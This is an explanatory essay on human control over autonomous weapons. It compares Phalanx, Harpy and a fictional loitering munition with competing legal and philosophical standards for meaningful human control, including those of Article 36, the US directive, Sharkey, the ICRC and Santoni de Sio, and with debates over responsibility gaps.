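# Human control of weapons that choose their own targets, and the older control problems of computer security and technology governance

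## What control means in engineering, in computer security and in war

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Selecting means picking out a particular target, and engaging means using force against it. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. For decades, warships have carried guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves. Armed forces now want weapons that search for targets over larger areas and with less supervision. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to debate what to do about autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

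Much of the debate depends on the meaning of "control". Different professions use the word in different senses, and an autonomous weapon can be under control in one sense but not in another. An engineer controls a furnace by holding it at a set temperature. An administrator controls a computer by deciding who may use it and for what. A society controls a technology if it can still restrict or redirect it. A general controls an army through orders that pass down a chain of subordinates.

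### Weapons that pick their own targets

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range. According to the U.S. Navy, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. In AFP's interview *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that crews supervise ship defences of this kind but do not approve each strike, because the missiles come in very fast. He considers the danger to civilians limited when such systems are used on the high seas against a target with a recognisable signature.

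Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. It searches for enemy radars, identifies them and destroys them, and its Israeli manufacturer, IAI (2025), calls it "fully autonomous". IAI advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is, and Palladyne AI, which sells it, gives a mission time of up to nine hours. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* dates Harpy's ability to hunt radars to the early 1990s.

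The definition depends on what a weapon does, not on how sophisticated its software is. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal. The weapon applies force when the measurement fits a stored "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The user therefore chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place of the strike, as the ICRC had noted in *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the states meeting in Geneva.

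A remotely piloted drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon. Its autopilot may hold the course, but human operators select the targets and fire the weapons, as the ICRC explains in a question-and-answer paper. Some drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes over on the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Guardian*. If the pilot has already chosen the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons either, because the software only steers them to it.

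The definition also excludes software that only recommends targets. Qubit also reports that the Israeli army used AI to compile target lists in Gaza. The ICRC puts such decision-support systems in a separate category and identifies a particular danger with them, which is that people may rely too much on their output. The distinction is sound but weak in some cases, because an officer who approves a list without checking it fills the human role in the procedure but has little influence on the result.

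Governments and scholars have also defined autonomous weapons in other ways. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, defines them almost as the ICRC does but exempts mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Britain's defence ministry formerly reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the ministry seems to have chosen its definition for that purpose. They make a similar complaint about scholars who require an autonomous weapon to change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, in the field. No such weapon could pass the testing the law requires, so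 the definition would settle in advance whether autonomous weapons are legal.

Lundgren and Wood think the broad definition also has faults. Read literally, it includes attack dogs, and even a chatbot that picks out foreign users and posts propaganda at them. It also excludes broken weapons, since they cannot select anything. Lundgren and Wood repair it by specifying "machine-based" systems that can identify, select and engage targets "if properly functioning". They grant that the breadth may be useful for elementary questions of control, and the expert group in Geneva has agreed on similar wording.

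### Approving, supervising, or only activating

A person can have one of three roles in relation to a weapon with some autonomy. The usual labels for these roles refer to a decision loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the categories of US policy.

| What the human does | Label | American category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the target of each attack | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | A guided missile that an operator fires at a chosen tank |
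| Watches, and can stop an attack | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Phalanx |
| Only activates the weapon | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Harpy |

The approval can come well before the strike. A "fire and forget" missile flies the last stretch alone but still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target. The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to qualify. The distinction is harder to apply once the target moves. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether a human or the software selected them.

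In American usage, a supervised weapon with an off switch is still autonomous, because it attacks unless somebody intervenes. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes "on the loop" weapons as semi-autonomous, but its own example favours the American usage. A commander can turn off a sentry gun that fires on anything moving in a zone, but while the gun is on, it selects and engages targets by itself, too fast for any human to monitor and react.

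Whether an operator is in, on or out of the loop is often a matter of choice. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. IAI built its Mini Harpy so that operators can call off an attack at any stage, Janes reports. If only a setting or a standing order separates the categories, outsiders will struggle to tell which one applied. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes.

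### An example: the search for a mobile radar

In a fictional example, a commander learns that a truck-mounted enemy air-defence radar is operating somewhere in a 50 km² area. An operator launches a loitering munition that flies at 100 km/h and may search that area for up to 30 minutes. Its seeker compares the radio signals it receives with a stored profile of the radar type, and the munition dives when one matches.

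The half-hour search is short compared with Harpy's nine hours. In that time the munition flies 50 km, so a seeker that sweeps a strip 1 km wide could cover the whole area exactly once. If the area is a square, its sides are about 7 km long and the munition crosses it in a little over four minutes. At 40 km/h, the truck could be 20 km away before the search ends, and another vehicle with a similar signal could have driven in. The munition carries only a description of the radar the commander has in mind, and other radars may fit it.

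### Control as a feedback loop

In engineering, control means keeping a measured quantity near a goal by acting on the difference between the two. A thermostat, for example, has a goal (20 °C), a sensor (the thermometer), a comparison (the room is two degrees too cold) and an action (switching on the heater). The heater warms the room, the thermometer measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats.

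Delay can ruin this arrangement. Anyone who has adjusted a shower at the end of a long pipe knows the trouble: the water is cold, one turns the tap, nothing happens, one turns it further, and then it scalds. In the simplest model, the temperature *y* changes at a rate proportional to the error as it stood τ seconds ago:

dy/dt = K · (r − y(t − τ))

Here *r* is the goal and *K* is the strength of the correction. The error dies away only if Kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of ten seconds, *K* has to stay below 0.157 per second. Above that, corrections arrive so late that they cause new errors, and the swings grow. Longer delays require weaker corrections, and if the event ends before any correction can arrive, there is no feedback.

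Two control loops can run while the example munition is in the air. In the inner loop, the weapon's seeker measures the direction of the signal and its guidance system steers toward it, many times a second. The outer loop is slower and runs through people. Its goal is the commander's intention, its sensor is the reports from the munition, and its action is an order to continue or abort. The human positions describe how much of the outer loop remains after launch. If the operator only activates the weapon, none of it remains, and the inner loop has to contain everything the commander wants from the start.

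The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He came to the subject during the Second World War, when he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Gunners could not correct a shell's course after firing. If a shell needed ten seconds to reach its height, a bomber at 480 km/h moved 1.3 km in that time, so the gunner had to aim where the bomber was going to be. Wiener treated the aircraft's past track as a statistical series and calculated the continuation with the smallest average squared error. The predictor never went into service, but the work convinced him that pilot, gunner and gun could all be described as feedback mechanisms.

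In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, Wiener drew a general warning from the gunner's predicament. He wrote that if people start a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot interfere before it is complete, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The first instruction matters more when there is less chance to correct it. A wrong setting on a thermostat does little harm, because somebody feels cold and changes it.

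In the example, the purpose put into the machine is to dive on an emitter that fits a profile. The commander actually wants to blind an air-defence battery without killing the people who live nearby. Gisel points to this gap in the interview with AFP, saying that a munition that hunts radars by itself may blow up a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use.

### Control against an opponent

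The writer Adam Elkus, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, compares several ideas of what it means to control technology, and reduces Wiener's to "Be careful what you wish for". Elkus notes that Wiener worries about a machine escaping its designer's intentions, and gives less attention to who the designer is or to people who only use the machine. For contrast, Elkus retells a story about Jessica, a teenager who can't afford to replace her old laptop and doesn't know how to protect it. By the end, its camera, microphone and keyboard are recording her for somebody else, though the laptop may be working exactly as that person instructed.

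In computer security, control means deciding who may do what. The classic scheme is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing that needs protection, and a list of permitted operations in each cell. Every request has to pass two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization establishes whether that user or program has permission. For the example munition, the table might let the operator launch and abort, let the commander do both and also change the search area, and let a technician load software but not launch.

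Weapons differ from thermostats mainly in having an opponent. Wind pushes a munition off course at random, while an enemy studies the munition first. A flaw that only one random input in a million would expose hardly matters in bad weather, but an enemy who has found that input can exploit the flaw every time. Elkus recalls that Wiener drew this distinction by comparing a demon that lashes out blindly with a more dangerous one that adapts like a player in a game. Elkus adds that computer security inherited its picture of the enemy from military organisations, which expected a well-financed foreign service, and that its tools therefore suit people like Jessica badly. Weapons, however, do face roughly that kind of enemy.

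An enemy can also influence what an autonomous weapon strikes without sending it a command, because the weapon responds to its surroundings. For example, a decoy transmitter that imitates a target radar can draw an attack without any access to the weapon's command system. Checking who gives the orders is necessary, but it does not prevent this kind of interference. The U.S. Department of Defense lists decoys, jamming, spoofing (the sending of false signals) and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure, along with coding errors. The ICRC concludes that operating these weapons is inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

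### Command, law and the steering of a technology

Armies had a theory of control long before engineers did, and theirs is about controlling people. A commander receives authority from above and passes part of it down with a task and limits, but remains responsible for the result. This can work even when orders are imprecise, because subordinates can fill the gaps, ask what was meant, or refuse an order that is plainly unlawful. A munition can do none of these things. The ICRC therefore resists describing what a weapon does as a "decision". It holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that humans must determine whether the attack is lawful.

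International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, gives them three duties. Distinction requires them to direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing less harmful means, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The facts behind each judgement can change within the munition's half hour, for example if a bus stops beside the radar.

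In a wider sense, control is a society's power to direct a technology, for example by banning a kind of weapon, restricting its use or no longer buying it. A state could lose this control even if its commanders were careful and its weapons secure. Elkus describes a school of thought that studies the "social shaping" of technology, asks who designs a machine and who benefits, and wants the people it affects to have a voice. But those people disagree, and Elkus cites Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in 1973 that problems of social policy have no definitive description and no objectively correct solution.

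In Elkus's account, the political theorist Langdon Winner is gloomier. Winner argues that once a technology has matured, its social origins explain little about its effects, and people depend on it so much that they adapt themselves to maintaining it. Elkus gives the example of armed forces that adopt information technology to decentralise, only for generals to find they cannot resist commanding corporals by video link. Fighting also speeds up, until analysts advise that forces can respond to machines only by delegating more to their own.

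American doctrine lends this some support. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026, and Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes them as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, a human initiates them. The stated reasons the forces may need completely autonomous systems are the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

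Still, people can resist this pressure. The users of Altius kept a human approver even though the hardware did not need one, and governments do rewrite their rules. In June 2026 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order for a new version of the Pentagon's autonomy directive. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the new version is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The Collingridge dilemma is the observation that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, so such efforts may come too late.

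### Three questions to ask of a weapon

For any particular weapon, these ideas of control reduce to whether it does what its commander intends, whether it obeys only those entitled to command it, and whether those responsible can still stop or change it. American policy already covers all three. The Department of Defense requires safeguards that match the possible consequences of "an unintended engagement or unauthorized parties interfering", and wants to be able to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

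A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The example munition might dive on an airport radar whose signal happens to fit the profile. Nobody has tampered with it and the abort command works, but the commander did not intend to hit this target. An enemy might instead copy the commander's credentials and move the search area, and the munition would carry out the new instructions correctly. Or the profile might be right and the credentials safe, but the bus pulls up two minutes before the dive. The passengers' lives then depend on whether someone can see the bus and get an abort command to the munition in time.

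Improving one answer can make another worse. An intruder may try to give orders over the same radio channel that carries an abort command. If the designers remove the channel, they shut the intruder out, but the munition keeps whatever purpose it had at launch. They also can't solve the problem by restricting the weapon so much that it never fires. The U.S. Department of Defense explicitly rules that out. It says reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job.

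## Competing definitions of human control over weapons

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". This promise excludes very little, because somebody always launches an autonomous weapon and sets it some limits. In that minimal sense, a human controls even a munition that picks its own target half an hour later. Campaigners, governments and scholars have since tried to define how much more a human must know and do.

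### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a reply to that promise from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. A few weeks after the minister spoke, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the promise with a 2011 defence ministry doctrine note. The note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that the step would be legal if the system properly assessed distinction and proportionality. The government had promised human control, but its doctrine left open the possibility of attacks that no human had approved. Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

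This standard has three requirements. Those who plan and launch an attack need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects there, and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the outcome. Article 36 added that setting a mission's parameters is not enough, because even a fully autonomous weapon would have some parameters set for it.

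The words "over individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". One attack may include several target objects, but in Article 36's view control lapses once a weapon makes a series of attacks that each call for fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. People soon dropped "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that speakers could now mean control over a weapon system, over its targeting functions or over each attack. A commander might control Harpy as a system, because it flies only on the commander's orders, without controlling any particular strike.

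Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase "meaningful human control", later restated the case for it with the political scientist Heather Roff. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, doesn't exercise control in any substantial sense. If the second premise is right, putting a human in the loop isn't enough to ensure meaningful control.

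The example munition, which searches 50 km² for a mobile radar for up to half an hour, is hard to judge by the 2013 standard. The commander knows the mission, and the operator launches the munition with a positive action. But nobody can say at launch why the munition will attack a specific emitter, because it hasn't detected one yet. If the attack begins at launch, a human started it with incomplete information, but if it begins when the munition dives, no human started it.

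Article 36 has since moved towards rules that might allow such a weapon. Its *Target profiles* (2020) calls for a ban on systems that target people, systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force, and systems whose users can't effectively understand those conditions. Users of any other system would have to understand it, take responsibility for it, and control when, where and for how long it is used.

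### The American phrase

The United States used a different phrase in its November 2012 directive on autonomy, which requires weapons to be designed so that the people who use them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version keeps the phrase.

Each part of the American wording is looser than Article 36's standard. A commander can finish judging before launch, whereas "control" suggests some power over what happens afterwards. "Appropriate" lets the amount of judgment vary without a stated minimum. "The use of force" is broader than an individual attack, so one judgment may cover a whole mission. The United States has openly defended this flexibility. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), by the lawyer Masoud Zamani for the Lieber Institute, discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems and quotes the American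 position that "a focus on 'control' would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. In the American view, no single level of human judgment suits every context, and computers may perform some functions better than people.

The American phrase still has some content. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) points out that the directive also requires a weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give them transparent feedback on its status, and to have clear procedures for switching it on and off. Under the American phrase, a commander could send the example munition out alone after judging that its profile, area and search time made an unlawful strike sufficiently unlikely. It is doubtful at best that Article 36's 2013 wording would allow the same launch.

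The expert group in Geneva now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control". Wood suspects that some states came to see "meaningful human control" as too political, but considers the new phrase a continuation of the same idea.

### Sharkey's five levels

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, draws on psychology to distinguish fast, automatic reasoning from slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning works well for riding a bicycle, but people who rely on it suppress doubt, invent intentions, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. For example, they may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy without noticing that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Deliberation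 can catch this mistake, but it takes time and attention, and stress disrupts it.

Sharkey therefore ranks weapons by how much deliberation they allow. The last column below applies the levels to variants of the example munition.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict | The munition at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | The operator studies a particular truck on video, then orders the dive |
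| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human has time to deliberate | It reports three emitters and the operator picks one |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable | It reports one emitter and waits for approval |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time for a veto | Unacceptable | It announces a dive and the operator has ten seconds to abort |
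| 5 | A program selects and attacks without a human | Unacceptable | It dives on any match and nobody is watching |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though a human approves every attack, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Level 4 adds time pressure and lets the attack go ahead unless somebody objects, although the law contains presumptions that protect civilians in cases of doubt.

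Levels 2 and 3 differ little in practice. If the munition finds only one emitter, a list with one entry is the same as a request for approval. Control then depends on how much the operator can see and how much time the operator has. Sharkey ends with five conditions that address this more directly: full awareness of the target area when a specific attack begins, the ability to notice and react to changes since planning, active mental participation, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Phalanx fails these demanding conditions because it gives its crew a veto at best. A howitzer crew also fails them when it fires at a map reference 20 km away and can't recall the shell.

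### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini kept Sharkey's scale but stopped trying to give each level a single verdict. Their 2019 paper adjusted the wording so that level 4 covers any supervised weapon whose operator can override its choices and abort the attack. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argue that a strict uniform rule would ban missile defences that hardly anyone objects to, such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, while a lenient one would let a weapon do anything once its mission had been properly planned.

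They begin with three roles for the human. The human should act as a fail-safe, catching errors that no engineer foresaw. For example, deliberately misleading inputs have led image classifiers to mistake school buses for ostriches, an error few soldiers would make. The human should also be someone a court can justly hold responsible. Finally, a human rather than a machine should make the decisions that affect people's lives, out of respect for the dignity of those people, including enemy soldiers.

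How much control these roles require depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini express this in "if-then" rules. If a weapon only defends against incoming objects and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting, level 4 is enough. If it attacks a target that planners chose in advance, it needs level 3, with the operator confirming that nothing relevant has changed. Anything without an internationally agreed exception defaults to level 1 or 2. Their rules exclude level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so narrow that the choice of target can reliably count as a human's.

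Under these rules, the example munition needs level 1 or 2, because it is an offensive weapon that looks for a moving target with people aboard and loiters in an area that other vehicles can enter. Its limits of 50 km² and 30 minutes would not earn it the exception to the ban on level 5, since Amoroso and Tamburrini refuse this even to a more restricted weapon, the British Brimstone missile. Brimstone has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. It can't loiter, so the operator has to be convinced that a target is already there, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still find a gap between the operator's decision and the missile's choice. The Royal Air Force judged an earlier Brimstone, which had only the autonomous mode, incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and ordered a version that let a human pick the target with a laser.

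This approach handles Phalanx and the munition more sensibly than a single threshold would. But states must agree on each exception, so one state could keep even an unobjectionable weapon under the default by withholding its agreement.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, proposes practical measures for human control. These are limits on the weapon itself (such as the types of target it may attack), limits on the environment in which people use it, and human supervision while it operates. According to the ICRC's summary of the report, the measures are meant to reduce the unpredictability of autonomous weapons or to compensate for it.

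For the example munition, the profile of a single radar type and the half-hour limit restrict the weapon. Choosing an area with no airport and few roads restricts its surroundings. Supervision means that an operator receives its reports and can abort the dive. One kind of measure can partly replace another, so an operator's ability to abort matters less over an empty desert than beside a motorway. But such measures also make the weapon less useful. If the commander cuts the search to ten minutes, a bus has less time to arrive, but the munition covers only a third of the area instead of all of it.

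The scheme identifies which controls a commander should adjust, but not how much control is enough. The ICRC (2021) went further in its official position, prompted by what it called a "loss of human control and judgement in the use of force". As Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise it, the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design. It would permit others under strict limits, with a human supervising and able to veto. The munition could be permitted because its profile describes a radar rather than a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also take the crew in the truck into account, and they prefer a treaty that forbids whatever states have not expressly allowed.

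### Tracking and tracing

All these standards assume some idea of what it is to be in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw theirs from the philosophy of responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person may see every reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to go out, because the process behind their actions doesn't respond to those reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

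The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts that bear on them. It borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For the munition, the test looks like this:

- If an emitter is a legitimate target, the munition attacks it.
- If the emitter were not a legitimate target, the munition would not attack it.

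This has to hold in a wide range of circumstances, and a good record in familiar ones is little evidence that it will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program seemed to work flawlessly, but a check showed that it was recognising the snow in which most of the wolves stood. The munition similarly recognises a radio signal that usually comes from an enemy radar, so it could mistake an airport radar with a similar signal for a target. It would also dive at the right truck if a bus had stopped beside it, although the bus would change the commander's mind.

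People can improve tracking without changing the machine. They can give a driverless car that handles cyclists badly a lane without cyclists, and they can limit a munition's search area to places without airports or buses. The tracking condition also does not require the human's reasons to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still controls it, and is guilty for that reason.

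Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible. Suppose the munition's programmers know that it confuses certain radars but think its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts responsibility but has had little training and believes the munition can tell the radars apart. Neither the programmers nor the commander meets the condition, even though they all acted in good faith.

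Wood objects to tracking, the requirement that a weapon follow human moral reasons. Wood argues that a thermostat does what its owner wants without responding to the owner's moral reasons. If the owner forgets to warm the room for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the owner still controls the thermostat. Similarly, a shooter does not lose control when a gust of wind moves the bullet. Wood adds that international law never requires a weapon to follow reasons.

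This objection works if the weapon alone has to do the tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sometimes write as if it did, but their definition covers the operators and interfaces as well as the machine. Under that definition, the commander can respond to reasons until launch, and an operator with a working link can afterwards. Without the link, nobody can respond to anything that happens in the last half hour. How serious this is depends on how much is likely to change, which is easier to estimate for an empty desert than for a town.

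The accounts then disagree about the same munition:

| Account | Nobody watches after launch | An operator watches and can abort |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Doubtful, since nobody knows which emitter it will attack | Better, if the operator learns which emitter and why |
| American phrase | Acceptable if the commander judged well before launch | Acceptable on the same condition |
| Sharkey | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
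| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, since they reserve this level for defensive systems |
| ICRC, 2021 | Unacceptable without supervision | Acceptable within strict limits |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Acceptable only if the surroundings are simple enough and someone understands the weapon | Easier to accept, if the operator can notice a bus in time |

### Who is responsible for a wrong strike?

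*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument for such a gap in 2007. He imagined an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could fairly be blamed.

Sparrow held that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. When a machine that chooses its own targets attacks the wrong one, the programmers may have warned that this would sometimes happen, and the more the machine learns for itself, the less its choices reflect theirs. The commander knew there was a risk but did not order that attack and could not have predicted it. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such machines would be unethical.

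The obvious answer is that the commander took the risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two versions of it. According to Susanne Burri, a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where it can reliably recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible. One who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the damage. Johannes Himmelreich offers a definition of control that doesn't require a commander to choose each target. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order the commander can give such that:

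- if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in those situations.

Since the outcome can be a probability, a commander may control a risk without being certain of the result.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that everything depends on the "relevantly similar situations". The commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan, and this confidence falls as more vehicles, people and other machines move around the battlefield. After an unforeseeable error, the commander can plead ignorance. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might convict nobody for a strike that would have been a crime if a human had chosen the target. Making the state pay for all civilian damage would help the victims, but it would not replace punishing individuals.

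Suppose the example munition destroys an airport radar. If the commander knew that the airport was in the search area and that the signals were similar, there is no gap in responsibility, because the commander caused a foreseeable disaster. If careful testing and accurate maps gave no hint of the danger, it was an accident of the kind that also happens with ordinary weapons. The hard case between these is one in which the manual exaggerated what the seeker could distinguish and the commander believed it. One can blame the manufacturer, or the officers who approved the training, but perhaps none of them committed a crime.

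The commander's answer therefore defeats Sparrow's argument when the weapon is simple and the surroundings are familiar. The munition follows a fixed profile, while Sparrow had in mind a machine whose choices its makers could no longer explain. It may be correct that the commander should not have launched such a machine, but anyone who says so accepts much of Sparrow's conclusion.

### Is the standard too vague?

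In the Lieber Institute article, Zamani argues that meaningful human control has not become a clear and enforceable rule. States have tried to fill in the details. The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report collects the abilities that they think humans must keep:

- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law;
- the exercise of judgment as far as IHL requires it;
- limits on tasks and targets;
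- limits on duration, area and scale of use;
- the power to change the weapon's objectives;
- the power to interrupt or deactivate it.

Zamani objects that this list mixes legal duties with technical features and treats a munition that can't return after launch the same as software that plans entire operations. He thinks the idea works better as a framework for reviewing and designing weapons than as a test for individual battlefield decisions.

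A legal standard can be vague and still be valid. IHL already forbids "excessive" civilian harm, although Article 36 noted in 2013 that nobody can say exactly where the tipping point lies. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly credit the success of "meaningful human control" to its "constructive ambiguity", which lets states that disagree still negotiate about it. This argument supports the phrase better as a starting point than as treaty text. A court can decide after an attack whether harm was excessive, but a government wants to know whether it may buy a weapon before it spends the money. Rules on target types, areas and search times would give it more guidance than either "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment".

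### The comparison with artillery

Wood accuses some advocates of proposing a "ban in disguise". Requiring humans to directly control every individual attack would prohibit all weapons that select their own targets, including missile defences that have worked for decades. The rule might even prohibit weapons with no autonomy, such as a warhead that scatters smaller charges over an area. Gunners and soldiers who lay anti-tank mines can't supervise the moment of impact either, yet few people conclude that they have no control over their weapons. In Wood's view, the deployer can exercise control beforehand by limiting the operation and choosing the target profile. A weapon that carries out these choices extends the deployer's will, and the deployer remains responsible for what it does.

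The comparison shows that control need not last until impact, but it does not make the munition equivalent to a howitzer. If half of a gun's shells land within 100 m of the aim point, they fall in a circle of about 0.03 km². The munition may strike anywhere in 50 km², an area some 1,600 times as large. A gunner chooses the place to strike, while the munition's operator chooses only a description of the target. Mines are a better comparison because they are also triggered by something that fits a description, although they stay where soldiers put them. Wood accepts that deployers must take more precautions as the distance and time between release and impact grow, but disagrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini about whether precautions can ever be enough for a weapon that searches for its target.

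### Control in the wider targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that the debate focuses too much on the person operating the weapon. In a modern air force, most human control is exercised before a pilot takes off, when many people choose and check a target, estimate the harm to civilians and select the weapon. The pilot may then release a guided bomb at coordinates that others supplied, without seeing the target.

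Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends this view to the designers, who choose the training data and the operator's display. Commanders set the conditions of use, and operators guide, observe and terminate the weapon's operation. The operators may have the least control, since they tire and can't always keep up with the machine. The Dutch government has taken the similar position that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call the "wider loop".

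This describes military practice better than the picture of one person with a finger on a button. It works best when planners know the target. If they have studied a fixed radar station for a week, the weapon merely carries out their decision. They can't study in advance a truck that the munition has yet to find, or a bus that is still 10 km away. Commanders also have a lot to weigh, and an official procedure that requires them to do so doesn't ensure that they can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether the staff can switch it off at once, whether the enemy can tamper with it, and how well its operators have trained.

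### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of control with one modelled on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. Under mission command, a commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. The paper takes control to mean direct oversight with the power to intervene, which they think wastes the speed of autonomous systems and relies on radio links that an enemy can attack. Kate Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a narrower idea, in which commanders would leave instructions in advance, much as patients do for their medical care.

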